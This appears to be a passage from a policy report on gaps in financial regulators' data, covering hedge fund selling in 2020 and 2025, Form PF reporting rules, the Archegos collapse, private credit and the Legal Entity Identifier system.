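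The 2024 version traces much of the selling to the funds' own risk limits. Many funds use a measure called value at risk, the loss a fund expects to exceed only rarely. The average fund in the study reported that it expected to lose more than 4.7 percent in only one month out of twenty, and in March it lost about twice that. Funds that were closer to their limits sold more. Among the large arbitrage funds, a fund whose capacity for risk was one standard deviation lower sold 12 percent more of its matched positions.

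Fear of withdrawals also contributed to the sales. Investors took out less than 2 percent of the funds' net assets that quarter, and the typical fund had at least 30 days' notice before it had to pay out even the first 1 percent. But funds whose investors could withdraw sooner sold more, presumably because they expected withdrawals to follow the losses. Funds ended the month with 20 percent more cash than they started with.

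The study argues that the funds were not simply selling to the Federal Reserve at a good price, since those that sold the most earned significantly worse returns afterwards.

If officials had known in mid-March that the funds still had their repo loans, they would have had little reason to expect more lending to stop the funds from selling, and good reason to favour buying bonds. The Federal Reserve did both on a huge scale, so not knowing this did little harm, but it would have mattered more to a central bank trying to intervene with less money.

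### How far hedge funds caused the stress

Banegas and colleagues estimate that large hedge funds sold a net $173 billion of Treasuries in March 2020. The value of the funds' holdings fell by only $141 billion because the bonds they kept gained value as yields fell. A fall of one percentage point in yields would raise the price of the average bond they held by about 6.8 percent. Yields fell by about 0.45 points between the end of February and the end of March, which raised prices by about 3 percent and added $32 billion to the value of the holdings. Adding this gain to the $141 billion gives the $173 billion estimate. Funds that were probably running the basis trade made $148 billion of the sales.

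Other investors sold too. The estimates for the whole first quarter are:

| Seller | Net sales | Share of its Treasury holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds | $266 billion | 20% |
| Foreign governments and central banks | $178 billion | 4% |
| Large hedge funds | $172 billion | 17% |
| Households | $152 billion | 8% |
| Other foreign investors | $72 billion | 3% |

The rows overlap because the official statistics count American hedge funds as households and foreign ones as foreign investors. Banegas and colleagues conclude that hedge funds sold heavily, but not out of proportion to other institutions, such as mutual funds.

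Kruttli and colleagues judge the funds more harshly. In theory, arbitrage funds should buy when prices move out of line, which helps to pull prices back. Kruttli and colleagues found no evidence that hedge funds did so in March 2020. They describe the funds as net consumers of liquidity, meaning the funds needed others to buy from them when buyers were scarce. Even funds with small Treasury positions beforehand, which had room to buy, stepped back.

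The two accounts are compatible, and two of the economists, Monin and Petrasek, worked on both. Hedge funds and several others made the stress worse. In 2026, Monin similarly attributed the stress partly to the rapid unwinding of basis trades, citing both accounts and a study by Daniel Barth and Jay Kahn, *Hedge funds and the Treasury cash-futures basis trade* (2025).

The size of that part is still uncertain. Banegas and colleagues estimate that hedge funds' holdings fell by $75 billion over the whole first quarter, while another set of Federal Reserve estimates, using a different method, puts the fall at only $19 billion. Month-end figures also can't establish the order of events within March. A fund that sold on 11 March helped to disrupt the market, while a fund that sold on 25 March did so when the Federal Reserve was already supporting the market, but the two look the same on Form PF.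 More frequent figures would fix this, but filing the form faster would not.

### April 2025

In April 2025 the trouble centred on a different trade. In an interest rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. The swap spread is the fixed rate on a swap minus the yield on a Treasury bond of the same length. It has often been negative, meaning that the bond's yield is higher than the swap's fixed rate.

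A hedge fund can try to profit from that difference. It borrows in repo to buy the bond and enters a swap in which it pays the fixed rate and receives the floating one. The floating payments roughly cover the interest on the repo loan. If the bond yields 4.5 percent and the fixed rate is 4.0 percent, the fund earns about half a percentage point a year.

The trade loses money if the spread becomes more negative. If the bond's yield rises by 0.1 points while the swap rate stays the same, a ten-year bond loses about 0.8 percent of its price, with no offsetting gain on the swap. A fund that put up $2 of its own for every $100 of bonds would lose 80 cents of the $2. In the basis trade, the prices of the bond and the future have to meet when the contract comes due, but the swap spread doesn't have to close by any particular date, so a fund may have to hold the position through large losses or sell.

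Monin estimates that these positions grew by about $175 billion between January 2024 and March 2025, to $295 billion. Traders reported that they expected regulators to ease the capital rules that discourage banks from holding Treasuries, which would have raised bond prices relative to swaps. On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. Treasury yields jumped, swap spreads fell steeply, and funds unwound about $60 billion of the trade that month and another $40 billion in May. By September the positions had returned to their earlier size.

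Sixty billion dollars is small compared with daily trading in the Treasury market, which exceeds $1 trillion according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury Market Disruptions and Policy Options* (2025). But most of that trading is purchases and sales that offset each other, and dealers have to absorb the rest. Market participants thought the unwinding had probably made conditions worse.

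Officials had even less information than in 2020. In early April, the newest filings described positions no later than the end of December 2024. The growth had accelerated in late 2024 and early 2025, so some of it was too recent to appear. The filings showing the March peak were due on 30 May, and those showing April's sales on 29 August. Monin published the estimates in June 2026, fourteen months after the event, and described the method for the swap trade as new, so probably no one at the agencies had a comparable number in April 2025.

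The lag here weakened early warning as well as crisis response, because quarterly data can show the growth of a trade that doubles over two years much better than that of one that grows rapidly over a winter.

Trump paused most of the tariffs on 9 April 2025, the market calmed, and the Federal Reserve made no emergency purchases, so there was no intervention for better data to speed up. Officials still had to decide whether to keep waiting, and they would have made a better-informed decision if they had known that some $235 billion of the swap trade was still in place at the end of the month.

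### Reports within 72 hours

The SEC had already tried to shorten the lag. In 2022, citing the turmoil of March 2020 and the wild trading in GameStop and other shares in January 2021, it proposed that large hedge fund advisers report certain events within one business day. The final rule of 2023 gave them 72 hours and took effect that December. These event reports, which Form PF calls current reports, cover only the adviser's qualifying hedge funds. The SEC proposed several changes to them in April 2026:

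| Event that an adviser must report | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|
| Extraordinary investment loss | Keep, and add the largest position behind the loss |
| Large increase in the collateral a fund must post | Keep |
| Missed margin call, or inability to meet one | Drop |
| Default by a trading partner | Keep |
| Loss of a prime broker, the bank that lends to a fund and holds its securities, or major new limits from one | Keep |
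| Serious disruption of operations | Keep, with a narrower definition |
| Large withdrawal requests | Keep |
| Inability to pay withdrawals | Drop |
| Suspension of withdrawals for more than five business days | Keep |

If the rule had existed in March 2020 and a fund had missed a margin call on Thursday 12 March, its adviser would have had to report by Sunday the 15th, the day the Federal Reserve announced its purchases. Under the one-day deadline first proposed, the report would have been due on Friday. Either report would have come more than two months before the quarterly filing and given officials the name of a fund in trouble. But it would have arrived at about the same time as the Federal Reserve acted, probably too late to prompt the purchases.

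Many funds that sold in 2020 would not have had to report. The rule counts a loss as extraordinary when it reaches 20 percent of a fund's value within ten business days, and the average Treasury fund lost 7 to 10 percent over the whole month. Event reports are much better at catching one fund in desperate trouble than many funds that each lose a moderate amount and all sell, which is closer to what happened. The trigger for increases in collateral might have caught more of the basis traders, since they posted substantially more margin than other Treasury funds that month.

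Event reports could conceivably make a run worse. If an official calls a fund's lenders the day after a report, the lenders may guess why and withdraw, as officials feared Lehman's trading partners would in August 2008. Confidentiality reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Funds might also sell early to avoid crossing the threshold for reporting to the SEC. Kruttli and colleagues found that funds near their own risk limits sold more. This second worry is speculative, and a 20 percent loss is so far beyond most funds' internal limits that they would usually have started selling long before.

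Advisers have complained that the rule requires them to file "as soon as practicable" and no later than 72 hours, so in the middle of a crisis they have to ask their lawyers whether they could have filed sooner. The SEC wants to remove "as soon as practicable" and keep the 72-hour limit, which seems sensible. It expects the small delay to do little harm and the reports to be more accurate.

The SEC's plan to stop requiring reports of missed margin calls is harder to defend. The SEC argues that a serious default will usually show up as an extraordinary loss or a jump in collateral, and that advisers struggle to monitor a trigger with no minimum size. In 2023 it considered limiting the requirement to large defaults but decided against it, because it wanted to learn of defaults early enough to help prevent trouble from spreading.

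The reports do overlap for a fund that loses a quarter of its value in a week. But a heavily leveraged fund can run out of cash after a loss well short of 20 percent, and then the missed margin call may be the only event it has to report. Missing the call also gives lenders the right to seize the fund's bonds and sell them. A minimum size for reportable defaults would deal with the complaint about trivial defaults and keep the warning, and the SEC's proposal asks for comments on that option.

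Raising the threshold for large advisers to $10 billion would remove many more reports. Advisers below the new threshold would no longer have to file event reports, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler, and the CFTC and SEC estimate that almost two thirds of today's large hedge fund advisers would fall below it. The earlier argument that the biggest firms hold most of the assets is weaker for event reports, because in 2022 the SEC wanted these reports partly to spot patterns among similar funds, which is easier when more funds report.

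Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't check whether any arrived in April 2025 or whether officials acted on them. Slightly more is known about the separate quarterly event reports from private equity advisers, which the SEC also wants to abolish. According to Latham & Watkins' *SEC and CFTC Propose Significant Amendments to Private Fund Reporting Requirements*, the SEC found after more than two years that these reports mostly reflected problems at individual firms and did not necessarily point to wider harm. This is weak evidence about hedge funds, because the private equity reports covered slower events, such as investors removing a fund's manager.

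### Late data and the clearing rule

The best defence of Form PF's record is that late data can still lead to better rules. In December 2023 the SEC adopted a requirement that firms send many of their Treasury trades and repo loans through a clearing house. Each side of a trade then deals with the clearing house instead of with the other side. The clearing house collects collateral from both and can offset a firm's purchases against its sales, which leaves dealers with more room to trade in a crisis. The Congressional Research Service lists better risk management and greater transparency among the possible benefits, though it notes that clearing does not deal with the concentration of risk. A clearing house has to know its members' positions every day to set their collateral, so clearing could give officials data far faster than a quarterly form.

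The dates fit the defence, since the two studies based on Form PF came out in 2021, two years before the rule. But Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, was already arguing for clearing in 2020, on the grounds that dealers' balance sheets had not kept pace with the growth of the Treasury market. The filings probably strengthened an argument that others had made without them.

Some of the evidence from the filings points to a drawback of central clearing. The repo loans that held up in March 2020 were mostly private deals between a fund and a dealer, outside any clearing house, and Kruttli and colleagues credit the relationships between the two sides. The pressure on basis traders came largely from their futures, where a clearing house recalculates collateral every day and a fund must pay at once or close its position. Moving repo into clearing houses would replace some of a dealer's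 discretion with automatic demands. That may still be worth it, since discretion failed badly in 2008, when lenders worried about whether dealers were solvent. But someone who had read only the Form PF research might have expected the clearing rule to have mixed effects on hedge funds in a crisis.

The rule has also been slow to take effect. The SEC has postponed the original deadlines by a year, to 31 December 2026 for purchases and sales of Treasuries and 30 June 2027 for repo, according to its *Treasury Clearing Implementation*. It has approved two more clearing houses for Treasuries, as the Treasury Department's *Central Clearing Implementation* (2026) notes. On 30 October 2026 it exempted some repo trades between related companies and some involving non-US firms, as EconoTimes' *SEC Narrows Treasury Clearing Scope for Some Foreign and Affiliate Repos* (2026) reported. If the dates hold,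 the requirement will apply to repo, the hedge funds' main source of borrowed money, more than seven years after the crisis that prompted it.

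## Who is left out: family offices, Archegos and private credit

Higher thresholds exempt some firms from reporting, but other firms never had to report. Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of one former hedge fund manager and did not have to file Form PF. When it collapsed in March 2021, its banks lost more than $10 billion.

### The boundary problem

Lawmakers usually limit a rule to a legal category, such as registered advisers, and set a minimum size. Charles Goodhart argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that when a rule constrains the firms it covers, they become less profitable than firms just outside its scope, so business moves to the firms outside.

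*The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report Goodhart co-wrote, adds that banks losing business to unregulated rivals open connected companies outside the regulatory perimeter to win it back, as they did before 2007 with off-balance-sheet vehicles. In a panic, money rushes back to the protected firms, and the unprotected ones have to sell assets in a hurry. Britain went through this cycle in the 1970s. Lightly controlled "fringe banks" financed much of a property boom and failed when the market collapsed in late 1973. The Bank of England had to organise a rescue of the better ones, and in 1979 Parliament extended the perimeter to all banks.

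A reporting rule should cause less avoidance than a capital rule. Filing a form costs money, but it doesn't stop a fund from borrowing. The main reason to avoid reporting is secrecy, so the incentive is probably stronger when the reports are public than when only officials can read them.

Firms and activities fall outside a reporting rule for different reasons. Some firms rearrange their business to avoid the rule, some activities grow outside it because of new technology or other unrelated changes, and sometimes lawmakers decide to leave a group out. A regulator who confuses these cases will pick the wrong remedy, because a firm that avoided the last rule may well avoid the next, while a firm that never thought about the rule will probably start filing once it is covered.

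Signs of avoidance include firms clustering just below a size limit, and business shifting soon after a rule changes but only where the rule applies. If an activity grows just as fast in places where no rule changed, avoidance is a poor explanation for it. Exemptions are easy to find in the statute, so it is more useful to check whether the original reason for them still holds.

Non-bank finance has grown to about half of the world's financial assets, and researchers attribute part of the growth in its lending to regulation. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) studied American mortgages. Banks retreated most in the areas where new rules constrained them most, and non-bank lenders filled part of the gap. The paper's model attributes about 60 percent of the growth in non-bank mortgage lending between 2007 and 2015 to regulation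 and about 30 percent to technology. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in corporate lending, where banks short of capital kept less of the loans they made and non-banks took on more. Both studies measured the effects of capital rules and supervision, so they don't show that firms would leave the banking sector to avoid reporting requirements.

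### How Archegos stayed out of sight

Sung Kook "Bill" Hwang ran a hedge fund firm called Tiger Asia until 2012, when he pleaded guilty on its behalf to insider trading charges. He returned his investors' money and turned the firm into Archegos, a family office (a company that manages one family's wealth).

The Dodd-Frank Act told the SEC to exempt family offices from registering as investment advisers. JD Supra's *SEC, CFTC and SDNY Charge Archegos* explains that, to qualify, an office must have only family clients, belong to the family and not present itself to the public as an adviser. The law on advisers exists mainly to protect clients, and a family has little need for government protection from its own staff. But that reasoning doesn't account for losses at the banks that lend to the family. Only registered advisers file Form PF, so the exemption also removed Archegos from the data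 on systemic risk. Hwang seems to have ended up with a family office because a criminal case closed his hedge funds, not because he wanted to avoid filing Form PF.

Archegos did deliberately avoid a different rule, the US requirement that investors publicly disclose when they own more than 5 percent of a company's shares. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022), Archegos generally stopped buying a company's shares as it approached 5 percent and switched to swaps. Its chief risk officer sent a daily report comparing each holding with the limit.

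The swaps were total return swaps, in which a bank pays the client any rise in a share's price and the client pays the bank any fall. The bank usually buys the shares so that its gains cover what it may owe. Because the bank owns the shares, the client has the profits and losses without appearing in ownership filings. The client puts up a deposit called initial margin. At a margin of 20 percent, a $100 million deposit supports a $500 million position.

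Archegos spread its swaps across about a dozen banks. Each bank could see the positions it held for Archegos but had to rely on Archegos for information about the rest. The SEC alleged that Archegos staff lied about those other positions, and in 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation. By late March 2021, Archegos's shares and swaps together were equivalent to more than 70 percent of the outstanding shares of GSX Techedu, a Chinese tutoring company, and more than half of those of ViacomCBS, an American broadcaster.

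Buying on that scale raises prices. When an Archegos analyst asked Hwang in June 2020 whether a rise in ViacomCBS was a sign of strength, he answered, "It is a sign of me buying."

| Date | Archegos's own money | Gross exposure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2020 | $1.6 billion | $10.2 billion | 6.4 |
| 1 January 2021 | $7.7 billion | $54 billion | 7.0 |
| 22 March 2021 | over $36 billion | over $160 billion | about 4.4 |
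| 25 March 2021 | $9–10 billion | $120 billion | 12 to 13 |

The first three rows come from the SEC and the last from what Archegos told its banks. The leverage ratio fell in early 2021 because rising share prices, driven partly by Archegos's own buying, increased its capital faster than it added positions. An official watching only leverage would have thought the firm was getting safer until the week it failed.

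### The default

Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the bank's directors commissioned, describes the week of 22 March 2021. On Monday, shares in ViacomCBS, a large Archegos holding, fell 6.7 percent. On Wednesday, Tencent Music, another large holding, fell 20 percent. Archegos paid Credit Suisse a margin call of more than $175 million that day, and the bank calculated that Archegos would owe another $2.7 billion on Thursday. That evening Archegos admitted that it couldn't meet the next day's calls from Credit Suisse or any other bank. Neither the head of Credit Suisse's investment bank nor the group's chief risk officer could recall hearing of Archegos before that evening.

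On Thursday evening Archegos asked its banks, on a joint call, to hold off while it sold its positions slowly. They refused. On Friday they declared it in default and sold the shares they held to hedge its swaps, and two of the stocks fell more than 27 percent that day. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley and UBS about $0.9 billion each, and Mitsubishi UFJ $0.3 billion. Banks that sold later generally lost more.

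The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market regulation in the EU, concluded in *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) that Archegos's collapse did not affect financial stability, because markets were calm and the banks had enough capital. The case is therefore a better test of whether officials could find a very large hidden position than of whether finding one would prevent a systemic crisis.

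### Which reports could have shown the position

If family offices had filed Form PF, Archegos's report for the end of 2020 would have been due on 1 March 2021, three and a half weeks before the default. It would have shown roughly $54 billion of exposure, about a third of the peak. The figures for March would not have been due until 30 May. Form PF doesn't require funds to name the stocks they hold, so officials would have seen that Archegos had a large, concentrated bet on shares, but not that the bet dominated particular companies.

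The event reports that the SEC introduced in 2023 would not have arrived in time either. Archegos probably passed the 20 percent loss threshold on Wednesday 24 March, so the report would have been due on Saturday, the day after the default.

The banks had to disclose the shares they bought to cover the swaps in ownership filings, but nobody could tell from the filings that one client was behind those stakes. ESMA cites an estimate that at the end of 2020 banks held more than 20 percent of three companies linked to Archegos and more than 40 percent of a fourth.

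Reports on the swaps themselves would have been far more direct. In the United States, firms did not have to report swaps on single stocks until 8 November 2021, more than eleven years after the Dodd-Frank Act and seven months after the default. The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) already required EU firms to report every derivative trade to a data repository that regulators can search, whoever the client was, so Archegos's status as a family office made no difference.

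ESMA's researchers went back through EMIR data on eight EU firms that had traded with Archegos. They found that the notional amount of Archegos's swaps rose by about 365 percent between mid-January and mid-March 2021. Five stocks made up 80 percent of its bets on rising prices. Its position in one stock was 35 times as large on 17 March as it had been the previous August. The banks revalued the swaps daily, so an official could have followed the build-up almost as it happened.

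But ESMA published these findings fourteen months after the default. *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* suggests that the industry was unconvinced, and risk officers doubted that such data would prevent a repeat. The researchers also already knew which name to search for. One week before the default, the EMIR data showed a position of just over 3 percent of the tradable shares in the stock they examined most closely, which is not alarming by itself.

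The data was also incomplete, because most of the reported trading had gone through banks in Britain, whose reports to the EU system stopped at the end of 2020. Credit Suisse held its Archegos swaps in British subsidiaries, so the EU data lacked the positions behind the largest loss during the months when they grew fastest. Nobody had moved the swaps there to avoid a rule. *Could global regulators miss another Archegos whale?*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, argues that regulators need access to derivatives data across borders to spot the next case.

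Even so, European regulators had detailed, nearly up-to-date data on a substantial part of the position, and nobody appears to have noticed it. Requiring more firms to report does little unless somebody searches the data for clients whose positions are growing too fast.

### What Credit Suisse did with what it knew

Credit Suisse had better information about its part of the position than any regulator, and its own money was at risk. In 2019 it cut Archegos's margin on swaps from an average of 20 percent to 7.5 percent, after Archegos said a rival bank charged less. In July 2020 an internal stress test put the bank's possible loss at $828 million, against a limit of $250 million. Archegos then exceeded the limit almost every week until it failed, even after the bank switched to a less severe test.

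In February 2021 the bank's engineers calculated that applying the margin rules for Archegos's ordinary share account to its swaps would require Archegos to post another $3 billion. The head of the unit responsible for checking the risk, who had previously worked in sales, asked for a gentler formula, which required $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored it. On 8 March a senior committee saw that Archegos had $20 billion of swap positions at the bank, four times as much as the next-largest client. The committee decided to ask for $250 million if talks had made no progress by the middle of the following week. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid $2.4 billion of earlier gains back to Archegos.

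The investigators concluded that staff had "all the information necessary" to see how serious the risk was. Some had raised concerns, including an analyst who worried that Archegos held the same stocks at other banks and that a general rise in margin requirements could force it to sell. Other employees received so many reports that they struggled to digest them.

This weakens the hope that regulators would have acted on similar data. US regulators may have had some of it, since *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, also on Risk.net, points out that swap dealers already file quarterly risk reports with them. Whether Credit Suisse's reports mentioned Archegos is not public.

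A supervisor who could see every bank's share could still have pressed them all to raise margins together, which would have left Archegos with nowhere cheaper to go. No bank wanted to be the first to raise its margin. Credit Suisse's staff were afraid of losing the client, and when someone suggested asking for $1 billion, the business side said that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Even if a joint increase had made Archegos collapse immediately, the collapse would have been smaller in January than in March, because its ViacomCBS position grew from $6.7 billion at the start of January to $28.6 billion on 22 March. But an official would have had to insist on the increase while the client was making enormous profits and had never missed a margin call. Officials did nothing comparable with LTCM's filing in 1998.

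### Proposals after Archegos

The main changes that took effect concerned swaps and the banks that sell them. The SEC announced in May 2021 that reporting of single-stock swaps would begin that November. International margin rules, which regulators had been phasing in for years, reached firms with more than $50 billion of derivatives in September 2021 and those with more than $8 billion a year later. Under the standard version of these rules, a client has to post 15 percent margin on a stock swap, twice what Credit Suisse was charging Archegos. The bank has to collect it even if the client files nothing with regulators.

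Proposals to make the client itself disclose more did not succeed. In December 2021 the SEC proposed Rule 10B-1, which would have required anyone with a swap position above a set size, including a family office, to report it promptly and publicly. The SEC asked for further comments in June 2023 but withdrew the rule two years later, along with thirteen other proposals (*Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions*, 2025). It said only that it no longer intended to issue final rules and would start again with a new proposal if it changed its mind. A 2021 bill would have limited the exemption to family offices with no more than $750 million. A House committee approved it, but it never became law.

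So US regulators could now find a position like Hwang's if they added up the swap reports from each bank. Other investors and the companies whose shares were involved still could not do so.

### Private credit

Private credit is lending by investment funds and other non-banks, typically to mid-sized companies. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, put the market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB warns on private credit vulnerabilities* (2026). The width of that range suggests poor visibility into the market.

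The Financial Stability Board's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) deals partly with gaps in supervisors' data. Supervisors have trouble measuring how much banks have lent to or alongside private credit funds, how much the funds have borrowed, and how much insurers have invested, according to The Asian Banker's *FSB flags supervisory data gaps across $2T private credit market*. American Banker's *Private credit opacity poses risk to financial system* reports that the available data is scattered or behind paywalls. Private credit loans rarely trade, so outsiders can't easily check the values funds assign to them. The board (2026) wants its members to close the data gaps and agree on common definitions.

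Private credit defaults are rising from a low level. Wealth Professional's *Private credit's retail boom is making regulators nervous* puts the rate at about 1 percent, or higher if deals in which a struggling borrower gives its lenders less than it promised are counted. Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks' Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026) notes that funds are also selling to wealthy individuals, and some face growing requests for withdrawals. But PwC's *FSB turns spotlight on private credit interconnections* (2026) points out that the Financial Stability Board did not describe private credit as a current source of systemic stress and proposed no new rules.

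Much of private credit's growth fits the boundary problem, since the capital rules of the 2010s made it more expensive for banks to lend to risky companies. Avoiding reporting doesn't explain the growth well, because many private credit funds already file Form PF, which has no category for them. The form defines a hedge fund so broadly that it includes many private credit funds, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The definition depends on what a fund's documents allow, so a fund that may borrow heavily or sell short can count as a hedge fund even if it only makes loans. The problem is therefore more with what the form collects than with who files it, because officials have data on many private credit funds but can't easily pick them out and total them.

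In April 2026 the SEC and CFTC invited comments on whether to define a private credit fund, how large one should be before it has to report, and what it should disclose (Mayer Brown, *SEC and CFTC Propose Sweeping Amendments to Form PF*, 2026). They also asked which risks in private credit matter most for the financial system, according to Seward & Kissel's *CFTC and SEC Propose Significant Amendments to Form PF*. Five trade associations sent a joint reply in June.

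A new section of Form PF would cover the funds' borrowing, and perhaps part of the banks' exposure, since large advisers already report their main lenders. It would do little about insurers. The agencies raised the idea of a new section in the same document in which they proposed to stop collecting the form from advisers managing less than $1 billion.

Two bankruptcies in September 2025 made the question more urgent. Tricolor, which sold used cars on credit to people with weak credit histories, went into liquidation on the 10th. First Brands, a maker of car parts, filed for bankruptcy on the 28th with more than $10 billion in liabilities. Prosecutors later alleged that Tricolor had pledged the same car loans to more than one lender. First Brands had borrowed heavily against its invoices, and its advisers investigated whether it had sold some of them twice.

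These cases may be weaker evidence for widening Form PF than they look. Tricolor's lenders included large banks that regulators already supervised, as private credit managers emphasized, and JPMorgan Chase alone lost about $170 million. In each case, the suspected problem was that each lender could check its own claim but not everyone else's, as had happened with Archegos's banks. A shared register of collateral might reveal that two funds had lent against the same invoice, but a quarterly total of each fund's loans would not.

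### How far to widen the perimeter

The industry opposes wider reporting partly because of its cost. The asset management group of SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, told the agencies in June 2026 that investors ultimately pay for the reports. It supported the higher thresholds and proposed that closed-end funds, which don't let investors withdraw at will, no longer count as hedge funds. These funds would then report once a year, which the group justified by arguing that their investors can't start a run. That argument is fair for runs by investors, but it doesn't address the banks that lend to the funds.

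The history of Form PF also supports SIFMA's position. When the agencies proposed the form in 2011, they expected it to help the stability council identify funds that deserved a closer look, not to contain everything officials might need. The Office of Financial Research could then send those funds specific questions. General reports from thousands of harmless firms might also bury the few that matter, and Credit Suisse's overloaded staff show how this happens. The business school INSEAD estimated that family offices worldwide managed $5.9 trillion at the end of 2019, and most of them probably do nothing that would interest a regulator.

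But officials can only send specific questions to a firm they know about. The 2011 plan, which works for funds that file, could not have worked for Archegos because no regulator had it on its list. ESMA notes that endowments and sovereign wealth funds, some of them very large, are also outside the rules that require funds to report.

Goodhart and his co-authors suggested that regulators start from the important markets, find the institutions whose failure would disrupt them, whatever their legal type, and let each one choose between shrinking and coming under supervision. They said that smaller firms that borrow heavily for short periods and hold assets that are hard to sell should also report, "except for the tinies", because these firms can do damage by all selling at once. They accepted that firms would cluster just below any size limit, which is partly the aim of a limit meant to keep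 firms small enough to fail safely.

A filing threshold based on exposure would also have been simple to apply to Archegos. If any investor with more than $10 billion of gross exposure had to file, whatever its legal form, Archegos would have been covered by the end of March 2020, when it had $10.2 billion. On Form PF's timetable, officials would have received its name by the end of May 2020, ten months before it failed.

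## Making data join up: the Legal Entity Identifier and the G20 Data Gaps Initiative

Suppose three banks each report to their supervisor that a client owes them $2 billion. One bank lists the client as Northgate Trading, another as NGT Holdings and the third as Northgate Trdg (Cayman), so the supervisor sees unremarkable loans to three different firms. If all the names belong to one company, it owes $6 billion, and its failure would hit three banks at once. The banks reported accurately and on time, but the supervisor also needed a way to tell that the three clients were the same, which wider coverage, better questions or faster filing would not have provided.

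A shared code solves this problem. In 2012 the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) for worldwide use. If each bank includes the client's LEI in its report, a computer can find the $6 billion in seconds.

### How the LEI works

An LEI has 20 characters. The first four identify the organisation that issued it, the next fourteen identify the firm, and the last two are check digits, which catch typing errors. To calculate the check digits, a computer turns each letter into a number (A becomes 10, B becomes 11, and so on up to 35 for Z), then picks two final digits so that the whole string leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. For example, the short code A1 becomes 101. Adding the check digits 86 gives 10186, which is 105 times 97 plus 1. If a clerk types A286 instead of A186, the number becomes 10286, the remainder is 4, and the system rejects the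 code. Check digits can't detect the error if a clerk enters the valid code of the wrong company.

A firm buys its LEI from one of several dozen issuers, such as Bloomberg or the London Stock Exchange, and pays to renew it every year. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) set up in 2014, accredits the issuers and publishes all the records for free. A committee of regulators oversees the foundation. In 2018 the committee had members from 46 jurisdictions and observers from another ten, according to the FSB.

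Each record has two parts. The first, which GLEIF calls "who is who", gives the firm's official name, address and similar details. The second, "who owns whom", names the firm's direct and ultimate parents.

Few firms would pay for an LEI unless a rule required it. American regulators have required LEIs in reports on swaps since 2012. The European Union requires them in derivatives reports, and since January 2018 investment firms there have had to get a client's LEI before making many kinds of trade for it. So many clients lacked one that regulators allowed a six-month grace period. India's central bank requires large corporate borrowers to have an LEI. The FSB's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) found that adoption worked best where regulators made the code compulsory, and that coverage was wide in privately traded derivatives and securities but thin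 elsewhere. Very few countries had gone beyond those markets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, *FSB thematic review on implementation of LEI* (2019).

### Lapsed codes and missing parents

The number of active LEIs has more than doubled since that review, from 1.4 million to 3,106,013 at the end of June 2026, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026). An LEI counts as active if the firm still exists, even if the firm has let the code lapse. About 1.2 million of the active codes had lapsed, leaving 62 percent in good standing.

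A lapsed code still identifies the same firm, so it would still reveal the $6 billion. But nobody has checked the firm's details in the past year, and the firm may have moved, changed its name or acquired a new owner. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) gives the system an average quality score of 99.99 out of 100. The score can be that high while 38 percent of codes have lapsed, because a record can pass every check on its form and still be out of date.

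Renewal rates vary widely by country. In the second quarter of 2026, about 90 percent of Japanese codes due for renewal were renewed on time, against about 2 percent of Chinese ones. LEI Worldwide, a company that sells LEI registrations, calculated that 60 percent of American operating companies' codes had lapsed by April 2026, against 15 percent in India. It attributes India's lower rate to the central bank, which ties the code to a company's continuing dealings with its bank. It also suggests that American and British issuers compete to sell new codes and neglect renewals. That is doubtful, because GLEIF ranks the United States as the second least competitive of the larger markets, after China. A simpler explanation is that firms renew when they expect to be asked for the code again.

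The FSB (2019) also blamed the business model, because it doesn't match the costs of LEIs with the benefits. In the invented case, Northgate would pay for the code, while its lenders and their supervisor would get most of the benefit.

The ownership data is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to measure risk. Suppose the three banks had lent to three separate subsidiaries of Northgate. Each subsidiary would have its own valid LEI, and the supervisor would again see three firms unless the records also named their common parent. Almost every firm answers the ownership question, but the answers at the end of June 2026 were:

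| Answer about the direct parent | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Has a parent with an LEI | 4% |
| Has a parent without an LEI | 4% |
| Has no parent under the definition used | 89% |
| Information is not public | 3% |

Many of the 89 percent are probably telling the truth, since a small independent company that needs an LEI to trade has no parent to name. But a parent counts only if accounting rules require it to combine the firm's accounts with its own, so a person who owns a company outright doesn't count. Bill Hwang would not have appeared as the parent of Archegos. When a firm did name a parent with an LEI, the issuer could fully confirm the link from reliable sources in only 51 percent of cases, and relied on the firm's word in 43 percent.

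Relationship data are better for investment funds. About 159,000 entities report how they relate to other funds or to a manager, and issuers have fully confirmed 86 percent of those links. Officials therefore have a better chance of adding up the funds that one manager runs than of adding up a corporate group.

### Documented uses and estimated savings

It is hard to find evidence that LEIs have sped up an official decision in a crisis. The most concrete example of governments using them is in sanctions. When the US Treasury added large Russian banks to its sanctions list in 2022, it included LEIs for some of them. A code helps other banks' screening software because a Russian name can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet. But the entries also gave the payment codes and national registration numbers that banks already used, so the LEI probably added convenience more than speed.

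The LEI is least useful for the hardest part of sanctions enforcement, which is finding companies that are sanctioned because of who owns them. American sanctions cover any company in which blocked people own half or more, even if no list names it, but the LEI system excludes data on ownership by people.

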